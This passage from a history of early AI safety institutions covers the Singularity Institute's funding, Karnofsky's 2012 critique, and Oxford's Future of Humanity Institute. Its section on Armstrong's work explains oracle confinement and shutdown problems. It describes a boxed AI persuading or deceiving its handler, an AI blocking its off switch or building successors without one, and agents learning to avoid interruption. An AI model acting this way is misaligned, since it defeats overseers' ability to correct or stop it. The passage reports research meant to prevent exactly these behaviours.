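Critics doubt that the wishes would agree. A devout believer and an atheist may each expect that more knowledge would change the other's mind. The result could also depend on how the programmers set up the prediction, such as which arguments the imagined people heard first, or how much they could change and still count as the same people. These choices are partly moral, so the programmers' values would still affect the result. Yudkowsky's rule protects against some of this, because a machine that finds no agreement does very little. But it would then do little about the other dangers that he wanted a superintelligence to prevent. In 2010 Goertzel proposed combining the values people actually have, partly because an extrapolated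 person might have little in common with the original.

### Emerson, Thiel and the Summits

In its first years the institute had one main researcher, Yudkowsky, and depended on the Atkinses, the couple who had founded it with him. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's analysis of the institute's tax returns, found that Yudkowsky was paid through research grants from 2002 to 2005. According to the returns, no money from the public went into these grants, because he was also an officer of the charity. The Atkinses presumably paid for much of them.

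Tyler Emerson, who became executive director in March 2004, found the institute a wider group of donors. He moved it from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That December Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, offered to match other people's donations up to $100,000. The challenge ran until 19 February 2006 and reached its limit, so it would have raised $200,000 including Thiel's match. The institute had started 2006 with only $95,105, according to its tax return. Thiel joined its board of advisers during the campaign. In 2007 he gave another $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000, so three men supplied most of that year's donations.

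Emerson, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil also launched the Singularity Summit, a conference on AI and the future of technology. The first took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Admission was free until 2008, when the institute began selling tickets and sponsorships. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, but by 2010 the event was making a small profit.

The Summits attracted people who might never have read a design document. The philosopher David Chalmers spoke at one and later wrote two papers on the singularity. Thiel met DeepMind's founders through the 2010 Summit and invested in their AI company. The speakers disagreed about whether advanced AI was dangerous at all, and Kurzweil was known for his optimism about it. Someone could attend every year without learning that the organisers thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone unless people solved a hard technical problem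 first.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, the internet telephone service, became the institute's other important patron of the period. He and Edwin Evans, a businessman who later chaired the board, matched $125,000 of donations between December 2010 and January 2011. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn valued the Summit as a place to spread ideas about AI risk. He also wanted more practical research, such as work on "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation among donors who have given at least $500,000 since 2000.

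In a talk at the Oxford Union in January 2023, Thiel explained why he had lost interest. He said the group had set out to build AI and make sure it was friendly. Around 2015, he said, he realised that its members no longer seemed to be working very hard on AI and had become pessimistic about it. In his view, they had gone from transhumanists to Luddites in fifteen years.

Thiel's account fits his long-standing complaint that technology moves too slowly, but it fits the dates less well. Yudkowsky had decided three years before Thiel's first challenge not to start writing the AI. But when Thiel first gave, the institute was still telling the tax authority that its purpose was to create a self-improving AI, and it kept Goertzel's project going until 2010. Thiel could easily have thought that he was paying for an AI to be built.

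### Income and pay

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* summarises the institute's tax returns for 2010 to 2013, which show its finances in its last years as the Singularity Institute and its first year under the new name.

| Year | Total income | Donations | Income from programmes, mainly the Summit | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $644,669 |
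| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $702,093 |

Most of the remaining income came from asset sales, which brought in $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013. The institute sold the Summit in December 2012, and the proceeds may account for part of both sums.

Yudkowsky's salary was modest for a Bay Area programmer. The 2009 tax return lists $95,550, but he explained that the payroll company had included his January 2010 pay by mistake. Twelve months' pay would have been about $88,000. According to *SIAI*, his salary had risen by 20 per cent in 2008, which implies about $74,000 in 2007. By 2014 it was $103,120. He told one reader that he spent roughly all of it and was not saving for retirement. When another asked whether the salary also supported his girlfriend, he answered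 that the money was his own and that donors had no vote on how he spent it.

The institute also received free advertising from Google. In late 2011, it opened an account with a programme that gives charities $10,000 of advertising a month, as Louie Helm, its director of development, recalled on its blog. He and a colleague needed several months to learn how to spend it all.

### Vassar, the researchers and a theft

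Emerson left in early 2009 and Michael Vassar became president. That year the institute started a visiting fellows programme, which brought students and other volunteers to the Bay Area for weeks at a time to write papers and talks. Many had found the institute through LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had opened that February. Vassar's interests ranged widely. The first activity the staff listed when Karnofsky (2011) interviewed them was his "Persistent Problems Group", a plan to assemble well-known experts to settle confusing questions in fields such as nutrition. In 2012 Vassar left to co-found MetaMed with Tallinn, using $500,000 from Thiel. The company researched medical questions for wealthy patients.

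Two of the early researchers moved the institute's work beyond Yudkowsky's designs. In a 2009 conference paper, *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*, Carl Shulman examined whether countries could avoid a race to build machines that would give the winner overwhelming power. He also wrote with Nick Tarleton about the difficulty of choosing a moral theory for a machine. Anna Salamon worked on forecasting and spoke about it at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. She also helped run the fellows programme and later led the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which grew out of the institute's training in reasoning. Visitors to the institute's forecasting website, The Uncertain Future, entered their own estimates of various technical developments, and the site calculated when human-level AI would arrive if those estimates were right. Visitors could also see which of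 their assumptions mattered most.

In November 2009 Amy Willey Labenz, an intern who had started two months earlier, discovered that a contractor had stolen $118,803 from the institute, whose budget for the year was $541,080. The institute promoted her to chief compliance officer in December and chief operating officer the following April, and it later recovered some of the money through the courts.

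In a comment on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Yudkowsky explained why the board reported the theft. The board had expected the news to discourage donors but reported it anyway, partly because it owed them honesty and partly because people who steal from charities often move from one to the next while each charity keeps quiet about the theft.

### Karnofsky's critique

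Holden Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of what they achieve. In a blog post, GiveWell (2010) published his view that AI posed enormous risks that deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong choice for donors. Readers kept asking him why. On 11 May 2012 he answered at length on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. His first three arguments concerned the institute's ideas.

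Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence with a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who compared the problem to cryptography. Cryptographers have spent decades proving that their systems are secure, and they still discover that a proof was wrong or that they had defined security badly. Karnofsky added that a machine with the right goals might have an inaccurate model of the world. He wrote that complicated plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one allowed for no experiments before the final test.

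Muehlhauser agreed that the task was extremely hard and named other ways it could fail, such as an AI's goals changing for the worse as it revised its basic picture of what exists. But he thought the objection counted against the institute only if there was a safer route, and Karnofsky believed there was one.

**Tools are safer than agents.** Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them and shows the driver the best. It doesn't take control of the car, and it has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky described both kinds of program in two steps:

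- A tool calculates which action would do best by some measure, given the data it has. It then explains the result to the user.
- An agent makes the same calculation. It then carries out the action.

He argued that almost all software could run as a tool, and that a very intelligent tool could help people design a safe agent, which might make all earlier work on Friendliness unnecessary. The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent but had published almost nothing to justify this.

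Yudkowsky replied that "explain the result" hides most of the difficulty. A machine that plans better than any human will often produce a plan that no human can check, such as a DNA sequence that supposedly cures cancer. It then needs some standard for choosing what to tell people. He borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease and the machine replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient believes it and kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would need the same specialists as a safe agent. He also denied that software asks permission by default, since cars adjust their own fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares without human approval.

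Muehlhauser added that agents are more useful than tools, so even if six teams stopped at tools, the seventh might build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument in his post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He wrote that a team reckless enough to build an agent for the sake of power would hardly slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was to stop such teams. A systems administrator who commented on the post described a less sinister route from tools to agents. He often wrote programs that answered a question, and once they did so reliably, he let them act without asking him.

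Later events partly supported both sides. The first widely used general AI systems answered questions, much as Karnofsky had expected, and did not have the kind of written-out goal to maximise that the institute had imagined. Then, almost exactly as the systems administrator had described, companies connected these systems to other software and let them act, because agents are useful.

Karnofsky thought the institute's theory would probably prove irrelevant, because its scenario needed too many particular things to happen. Specialised programs might change the world beyond recognition before general AI arrived. Programmers might also find that making a system intelligent and making it helpful were much the same job, as they seemed to be for Siri, Apple's voice assistant. He put the chance at over 90 per cent that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless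 or unimportant. He had told Tallinn in 2011 that some of the work seemed "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

Muehlhauser answered that the institute did not need to know how AI would be built. A research team would develop expertise in the whole problem, including which research was likely to stay relevant. He also argued that the danger did not depend on an intelligence explosion. If computers became powerful enough long before anyone found the right software, people could copy the first human-level AI billions of times as soon as it existed. His version of the case was much easier to defend than the one Karnofsky had attacked, but he admitted that the institute had not yet written much of it down. Karnofsky was largely right about the detailed designs of 2001 and 2004, which barely covered systems that learn from huge amounts of data. He was wrong to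 expect the problem of goals to disappear, and he later became one of the largest funders of work on it.

### The institute as an organisation

Karnofsky's remaining complaints were about the people and how they worked. He wrote that the institute's arguments were vague and that it had few impressive supporters. He doubted that Thiel and Kurzweil agreed with its central claims, and guessed that they gave because of the Summit or a general interest in ambitious technology. The staff seemed to him to believe they were unusually rational without the achievements to prove it, and to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI. The theft suggested to him poor hiring or poor financial controls.

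Supporters often told Karnofsky that the cause deserved money even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected this reasoning and pointed out that Yudkowsky and Vassar did too. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for future grants, because he thought withholding it from the institute would do more for the institute's mission than giving it.

Muehlhauser accepted much of the criticism of the organisation and had said so before the post appeared. He conceded that staff had often overestimated their own rationality, and that the leaders had been "pretty irrational" about running an organisation. He defended the blog posts and training as a way to find the donors and mathematicians that a research team would need. He cited the third edition of the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, as evidence of outside recognition because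 it discussed Friendly AI. He disagreed about withholding money, because he thought reforming the institute would be easier than building a new one, and reform cost money.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never claimed to be good at managing people and had kept looking for someone else to do it. Donors kept giving while the institute was badly run, which allowed it to survive long enough to find Muehlhauser. Donors who give out of trust can rescue an organisation, but they can also let its faults go uncorrected for years. The institute was more than ten years old when Karnofsky published the first thorough outside review of both its reasoning and its management.

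### What changed

Many of the reforms began before the critique. Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011, became a researcher that September and was executive director by November. He had no management experience, so he read introductory books, including *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, and asked people who had solved similar problems. When he called the institute's advisers, most told him, "Nobody from SingInst has ever asked me for advice before!"

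The institute set up a donor database, published a strategic plan and began to issue monthly progress reports. Three or four people now checked its bank accounts regularly. Some readers pointed out that most of these improvements had cost very little, so a shortage of money could not explain why nobody had made them earlier. Others, who had worked in small charities, thought the delay was normal. An independent audit had to wait, and in 2012 Muehlhauser ranked finding free accounting help about 27th on his list of urgent tasks. However, an older version of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an independent accountant's review for that year.

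Next the institute gave up most of its activities other than research. CFAR took over its rationality training in 2012. In December Singularity University, a company that ran courses on new technology, bought the Summit. The company's leaders wanted to avoid confusion between two organisations with "Singularity" in their names, and the institute agreed to change its own. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013, though some histories date it to 2012. Researchers had warned that they would feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or partisan-sounding name. A month later, *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (MIRI, 2013) described the change as a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. Spending fell by nearly half that year while donations rose by about a third, so selling the Summit did not drive donors away.

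The new programme had already started with a workshop in November 2012. MIRI (2013) names four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They worked on a problem that any self-improving AI would face. Before it replaces itself with a new version, it needs a reason to trust that version's conclusions. But a theorem by Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, or that whatever an equally powerful successor proves is true.

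Part of the trouble comes from sentences that refer to themselves, such as "this sentence is false". The four looked for a way round it by using probabilities in place of plain truth and falsehood. Let P(φ) be the probability that the system gives to a sentence φ. They required that for any two fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The system is certain of its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect. If a sentence G means "the system gives G a probability below 0.5", then P(G) must be exactly 0.5. If P(G) were lower, the system would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were higher, the system would be certain that G was false, so P(G) would have to be 0. At 0.5 there is no contradiction, because the system never knows the exact figure and so cannot tell whether G is true.

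The participants proved that a consistent assignment of such probabilities exists, but the proof gives no practical way to calculate it. Christiano was still developing the result in October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Yudkowsky's next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

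## 2005 to 2016: Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

The Singularity Institute depended on a few private admirers, but Nick Bostrom found a patron, James Martin, who gave through a university. Martin had studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and made a fortune by writing, lecturing and consulting on information technology. In *The Wired Society* (1977) he predicted the spread of personal computers. By the early 2000s he lived on his own island in Bermuda and believed that humanity faced a "make or break century".

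### James Martin's gift

Martin gave Oxford an endowment in June 2005 to set up the James Martin 21st Century School, later renamed the Oxford Martin School. The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* reported that the university had invested the £60 million to produce about £3 million a year. Ough puts the gift at more than £70 million. The School was to study problems such as climate change, ageing populations and epidemics. According to Guinnessy's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005), Martin thought academics had become too specialised to deal with them.

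Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He learned of Martin's plans through Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who ran the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and shared Bostrom's interest in human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or devices to raise people's abilities above the normal range. Bostrom took his case to the university office that deals with donors. His staff liked to say that Oxford then seated him beside Martin at a dinner, where he talked about existential risk until he won Martin over. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point, and he no longer remembers which dinner happened when. Martin died in 2013, so the story comes from second-hand memories.

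The School agreed to pay for a few people for three years, and Bostrom called the result the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Savulescu received money for his own programme, the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences. Its *BEP Newsletter* (2006) describes FHI as its "fellow James Martin Project" and advertises weekly graduate seminars on the topics of both. FHI shared offices with Savulescu's centre in Littlegate House, near Pembroke College.

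Ordinary academic funders would probably have refused to fund FHI. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, writes that such funders want a prestigious topic, a record of results, a clear target and an obvious place in one discipline, and that FHI had none of these. Like the Singularity Institute, it needed a patron to get started. But Bostrom's patron gave the money to a university, which made FHI more respectable but also required it to follow the university's hiring rules.

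### The staff

Anders Sandberg was one of the first people Bostrom hired. At his interview in July 2005 he explained some neuroscience to members of the philosophy faculty and showed that he could design websites. He started in January 2006 and lodged with Bostrom in the house of Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the time.

Toby Ord, a computer scientist who had turned to philosophy, was another early recruit. In 2009 he and a graduate student, Will MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. Effective altruism grew partly out of it. Eric Drexler joined the institute in 2011. Stuart Armstrong, who joined in September 2011, and Daniel Dewey, who joined in 2012, were the first two researchers it hired specifically for technical work on AI safety. Robin Hanson was a research associate, and the institute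 supported his blog *Overcoming Bias* when it began in 2006.

Nobody at FHI had to teach. Bostrom compared his researchers to jewels that needed a setting made for them, and he wanted them to have as few distractions as possible. But they had much less security than tenured professors. Contracts lasted two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that about 30 per cent of staff were offered an extension. He defends the short contracts on the grounds that a university can hardly dismiss anyone, so they let Bostrom take risks on unusual people. He adds that they selected for people who loved the work more than their careers, but they must also have selected for people who could afford to be out of a job in two years.

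### The accounts

In a footnote to the final report, Sandberg gives the institute's sources of funding before the large grants of later years. The averages and shares below are based on his totals and count every calendar year in each period as a full year.

| Source | Period | Total | Average per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | £186,000 | 31% |
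| Martin School, technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | £400,000 | 29% |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | £225,000 | 22% |
| Private donors | to the end of 2015 | £0.76m | £76,000 | 18% |

In the early years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers. A contributor to LessWrong estimated in 2011 that a postdoctoral researcher cost about $200,000 for two years, or roughly £62,000 a year. At that rate, the School's grant of £186,000 a year was enough for three researchers and almost nothing else, so Bostrom's own salary, the workshops and the travel needed other funding.

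In the year to September 2009, FHI had a budget of about £460,000, then worth roughly $700,000, which was somewhat more than the Singularity Institute had in 2009. About half came from the School and half from donors, who gave £230,987. One unnamed philanthropist gave £161,308 of that, about a third of the whole budget, so FHI, like the Singularity Institute, would have been in trouble if one person had lost interest.

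Sandberg attributes 60 per cent of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20 per cent to Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. This is about right, since his totals work out to 60, 22 and 18 per cent. His £760,000 total for private donors may not include £225,000 that a private donor added to the technology programme. If it doesn't, the shares are 57, 21 and 22 per cent.

The 60/20/20 split appears to leave out money from the European Union. The EU paid for FHI's first major project, and in 2015 the European Research Council awarded Bostrom €2 million to study decisions under great uncertainty. The money for the first project may have gone through another part of the university, and most of the 2015 award paid for work after that year. The percentages also leave out the research grants that Bostrom and a colleague received from the Future of Life Institute in 2015. So FHI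 depended on competitive grants more than the split suggests.

The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of the School's direct funding, but the School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015. The technology programme, which Bostrom directed from its launch in September 2011, probably explains the difference.

The institute's finances remained insecure even after the success of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It had only about £327,000 in unrestricted reserves when Open Philanthropy considered giving it a large grant in 2017.

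### Research that paid the bills

The EU's money went to ENHANCE, a project on the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. FHI and Savulescu's centre worked on the part about improving memory, attention and intelligence. The researchers wrote the reports the EU required while also creating what Sandberg calls "a protected space" for the questions they cared about more.

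In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect bias in favour of the status quo. Suppose someone objects to a drug that would make people more intelligent. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be good to make people less intelligent. If the objector says no, they believe the present level is the best one, and they ought to have a reason. For example, human bodies and institutions may have adapted to the present level, or the change might cost too much. An objector who can find no such reason is probably just attached to the familiar.

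Sandberg and Bostrom added a test for proposed enhancements, which was to ask why evolution had not already made the change if it would be so good for people. Conditions may have changed, since a larger energy supply for the brain might have been fatal when food was scarce but harmless now. Evolution also favours whatever leaves more descendants, which may not be what people value, and it cannot produce some designs. If none of these explanations fit, they expected the change to have a hidden drawback. Sandberg also wrote with Savulescu about drugs that might strengthen or weaken romantic love.

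By Sandberg's count, the small team produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. He admits that much of this work did more to satisfy grants, or to make the institute look like a normal academic department, than to advance its purpose. Members of the faculty sat on the hiring panels, so a candidate's work had to make sense to them. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* even lists a 2007 book of essays on Wittgenstein among the publications.

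In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, a reader remarked that only Bostrom and Sandberg seemed to be doing research on the risks of AI. A member of the institute answered that without enough unrestricted gifts "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that it would be unfortunate if donors held the resulting irrelevant work against them. FHI did that work because it lacked private money, and the work was part of the reason donors gave so little.

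The EU grant at first kept Bostrom and Sandberg close to their interests, because both had been transhumanists for a decade and would have studied enhancement anyway. By 2010, however, they thought enhancement would matter less over the coming years than AI and global catastrophes, and academic debate about enhancement had settled into fixed positions. To move the staff to a new subject, they needed money with fewer conditions, which the Martin School supplied through the technology programme. The programme's remit was long-range technological change in general, which covered both AI and Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 study of automation, known for the estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk.

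### The insurers

Amlin's money had a clearer effect on what the institute studied. Insurers use computer models to estimate their losses from hurricanes and earthquakes, and most get their models from the same few suppliers. Amlin, which insured other insurers, wanted to know whether relying on the same models could bring down the whole industry, much as shared assumptions about mortgages had damaged the banks in 2007 and 2008.

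Suppose that ten insurers each have a 5 per cent chance of relying on a badly wrong model. The chance that all ten fail together is about one in ten trillion (0.05 to the tenth power) if their models are unrelated, but 5 per cent if they all use the same one. Using unrelated models makes an average insurer no safer, but its competitors can survive its mistake.

Sandberg, Armstrong and their colleague Nick Beckstead also studied how errors survive in models. Programmers look hard for a mistake when a result surprises them but stop looking when it seems reasonable, so the errors that remain are those that produce the results they expected. The collaboration ended in 2015 with a scoring system for this kind of shared risk, and another Oxford institute took over the research.

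Sandberg calls the project useful but "not a natural fit". The project brought the institute more money per year than Martin's first grant had, and in return two of the institute's few specialists in superintelligence spent part of their time on hurricane models. Still, it gave them practice with a problem they had already met elsewhere, that of deciding how far to trust a calculation about a disaster that has never happened.

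### Sandberg and the brain emulation roadmap

In May 2007 the institute held a two-day workshop on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into software. The Extropians had called this uploading. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the discussions into *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), which described a three-step process.

1. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph the slices under microscopes.
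2. Software traces the neurons and their connections through the images and works out how each part should behave.
3. A computer runs the resulting model, connected to a real or simulated body.

Nobody knew how much detail the copy would need. If a neuron only adds up its incoming signals and fires when they are strong enough, a map of the connections and their strengths might be sufficient. If the chemistry inside each cell also affects thought, the model has to include it. Most of the workshop's participants expected the necessary detail to fall between these two levels. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the simpler model would need about 10¹⁸ calculations per second and the chemical one about 10²⁵, ten million times as many. By their projection of computer prices, a million-dollar computer could run the simpler model from 2019 and the chemical one from 2044.

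The roadmap's main contribution was to turn a vague hope of emulating brains into measurable problems, such as how detailed microscope images had to be and which features of a cell affected its neighbours. It didn't establish that emulation would work. Images of dead tissue, for example, may not show how strongly a living connection carried its signals. Hanson based *The Age of Em* (2016) on the idea of emulation, expanding the economic argument he had published in *Extropy* in 1994.

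Sandberg later asked how people should treat such copies. Researchers would presumably emulate a mouse before a human being, and a failed emulation might be in pain. In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), he suggested that people assume a copy can have every mental property the original had, and treat it accordingly. This rule could lead people to waste sympathy on software that feels nothing, but Sandberg thought that was better than mistreating software that can suffer.

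### When the analysis may be wrong

The institute's most useful argument about risk came from Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand, a researcher who worked at FHI from 2006 to 2008. They were responding to fears that a new particle accelerator might create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that the chance was minute. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that this figure holds only if the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the analysis is correct, then

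P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the physicists' analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and the risk would be one in 10,000 if theirs is flawed. The possibility that the analysis is sound contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The total is about a hundred times the published estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the physicists made a mistake.

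The flaw can be in the theory, the model built from it, or the arithmetic. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would not take part in the reaction.

Leaving out the second term amounts to guessing that it is zero, which is worse than estimating it. Critics can still object that any estimate is mostly guesswork, because nobody can measure how dangerous an accelerator would be if the physics of accelerators were wrong, and a gloomy enough guess would condemn any experiment. If a second analysis reaches the same conclusion by a completely independent route, the chance that both are flawed falls to one in a million. Under the formula, the possibility of error would then add only one in ten billion to the original risk. According to Sandberg, the three found weaknesses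 in the earlier accelerator analyses and showed how to make later ones stronger.

The argument also limits what AI safety researchers can offer. Karnofsky's distrust of any proof that an AI was Friendly rested on similar reasoning.

Past survival can also make a danger look rarer than it is. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, a Serbian astronomer, worked with Sandberg and Bostrom on this bias, which they called the "anthropic shadow". If a catastrophe struck 50 of 100 planets like Earth and killed all intelligent life nine times out of ten, 55 planets would still be inhabited. Only five of those, or 9 per cent, would have the catastrophe in their historical records, although the true rate was 50 per cent. The other 45 planets it struck would have no one left to count it. The effect is strong only for disasters that usually kill everyone, so it barely changes estimates for ordinary earthquakes or floods.

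Bostrom and Sandberg also wrote with the philosopher Thomas Douglas about the harm well-meaning people can do when each is able to act alone. Suppose ten laboratories can each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publication would do good. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. They called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" and advised people in such a position to give weight to the judgement of the others. A group that follows this advice may, however, suppress something valuable because most of its members are wrong.

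### The 2008 conference and book

In July 2008 FHI held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, attended by specialists in very different dangers. The term covers existential risks and lesser disasters, such as a pandemic that kills tens of millions, so an expert on asteroids or nuclear war could attend without accepting Bostrom's views about posthumanity. Yudkowsky was among the speakers.

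Sandberg and Bostrom handed out an informal questionnaire at a conference on catastrophes. The median estimate of the chance that humanity would become extinct before 2100 was 19 per cent. The median estimate for extinction through superintelligent AI was 5 per cent, the same as for nanotechnology weapons. People who attend such a conference are likely to be more worried than average, so the survey is better evidence of what this small group believed than of how great the danger is.

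Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, that September. It had chapters on asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. It also included two essays by Yudkowsky, one on cognitive bias and one on AI, which until then had circulated mainly among his own readers. Publication by a university press gave other academics a version they could cite, which mattered more because the field had no journal.

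### Armstrong and the control of AI

The institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011. Armstrong's appointment later that year gave it someone to work full time on controlling AI.

One of Armstrong's first projects examined how well people predict when human-level AI will arrive. With Kaj Sotala, a researcher connected to the Singularity Institute, he analysed 95 dated predictions. Experts disagreed widely, and their forecasts looked much like those of amateurs and like earlier forecasts that had already failed. Forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing. Armstrong and Sotala argued that poor forecasts were to be expected, because forecasters learn to judge well only when they get frequent feedback. The result is a reason to distrust any precise date, but it is not evidence that AI was far away.

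Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom then studied "oracles", AIs that only answer questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) considers ways of keeping an oracle safe, such as cutting it off from networks, restricting its answers and giving it goals that leave it no reason to escape. Each method has a weakness. An isolated machine must still communicate with someone, and it may persuade or deceive that person. A machine limited to "yes" and "no" is harder to misuse but much less useful. The three concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an AI free to act, though still dangerous. This put them between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky in that year's argument about tools and agents.

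Armstrong's most original idea concerned how to switch a machine off. Consider an AI that expects to score 100 points if it carries on working and 10 if someone presses its off switch. It has a 90-point reason to stop anyone from reaching the switch. In *Utility Indifference* (2010), written before he joined the staff, Armstrong proposed to pay the machine compensation. If U₁ is its score for normal work and U₂ its score for shutting down, then after someone presses the switch it receives

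U₂ + E[U₁ | not pressed] − E[U₂ | pressed],

where E stands for the expected value. In the example, the machine gets its 10 points for shutting down plus another 90. It now expects 100 points either way and has no reason to prevent the press or to cause it.

Armstrong developed the problem further with Yudkowsky and two other MIRI researchers, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. *Corrigibility* (2015) used its title word for an AI that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. The paper required such an AI to shut down when told to, to neither block the switch nor press it itself, and to make sure that any machine it builds will also obey. Compensation fails the last requirement. A compensated AI gets the same score whether or not anyone presses the switch, so it has no reason to keep the switch working. If repairing a loose wire lowers its score by a tenth of a point,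 it will leave the wire loose, and it may build a successor with no switch. The four found no design that met every requirement.

Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind found a better answer to a simpler version of the problem. Many AI systems learn by trial and error from rewards, and one that an operator keeps interrupting may learn to avoid the operator. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) proved that some common learning methods do not acquire this habit in the long run, and that others need only a small change. The proof covers machines that learn from repeated interruptions, but not a machine that understands what the off switch is for and plans around it.

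Armstrong also worked with Bostrom and Carl Shulman on a model of a race to build powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest ability minus safety. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Suppose one team's ability is 0.6 and its rival's is 0.5, both know this, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The rival will drop all its precautions to reach 0.5, so the leader must keep its safety level just under 0.1 to win. The chance of disaster is then about 90 per cent.

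In this model, more teams and greater hostility usually make the race more dangerous. Better information can too, because a team that knows exactly how close its rival is can work out how much safety it must give up to win. The model leaves out customers, regulators and the possibility that careful work makes a product better, so its percentages mean little. The finding about information is more useful, because people usually assume that openness between competitors makes a race safer.

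### A second centre at Cambridge

In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Tallinn provided early money. Rees had once placed Vinge on the "visionary fringe", but his standing as a former president of the Royal Society now gave the subject authority. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, did much of the practical work and became the centre's first executive director. Sandberg writes that Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on the bus between Oxford and Cambridge.

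The new centre gave researchers another employer and funders another place to donate, so the academic study of existential risk no longer depended entirely on Bostrom's institute. Four years later the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, paid £10 million for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Cambridge led it and Oxford was a partner.

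## 2006 to 2013: Hanson, Yudkowsky and the rationality blogs

On 20 November 2006, Robin Hanson opened a group blog called Overcoming Bias with a post on how to join it, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias*. Three days later, a notice on another blog, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), named Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hal Finney and Peter McCluskey as Hanson's partners and described Overcoming Bias as part of FHI. A few dozen people wrote for the blog, and Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, according to Overcoming Bias' *About*, though some timelines credit Yudkowsky alone. The blog's theme was that people's beliefs go wrong in predictable ways, and that people tend to think they have corrected for this when they haven't.

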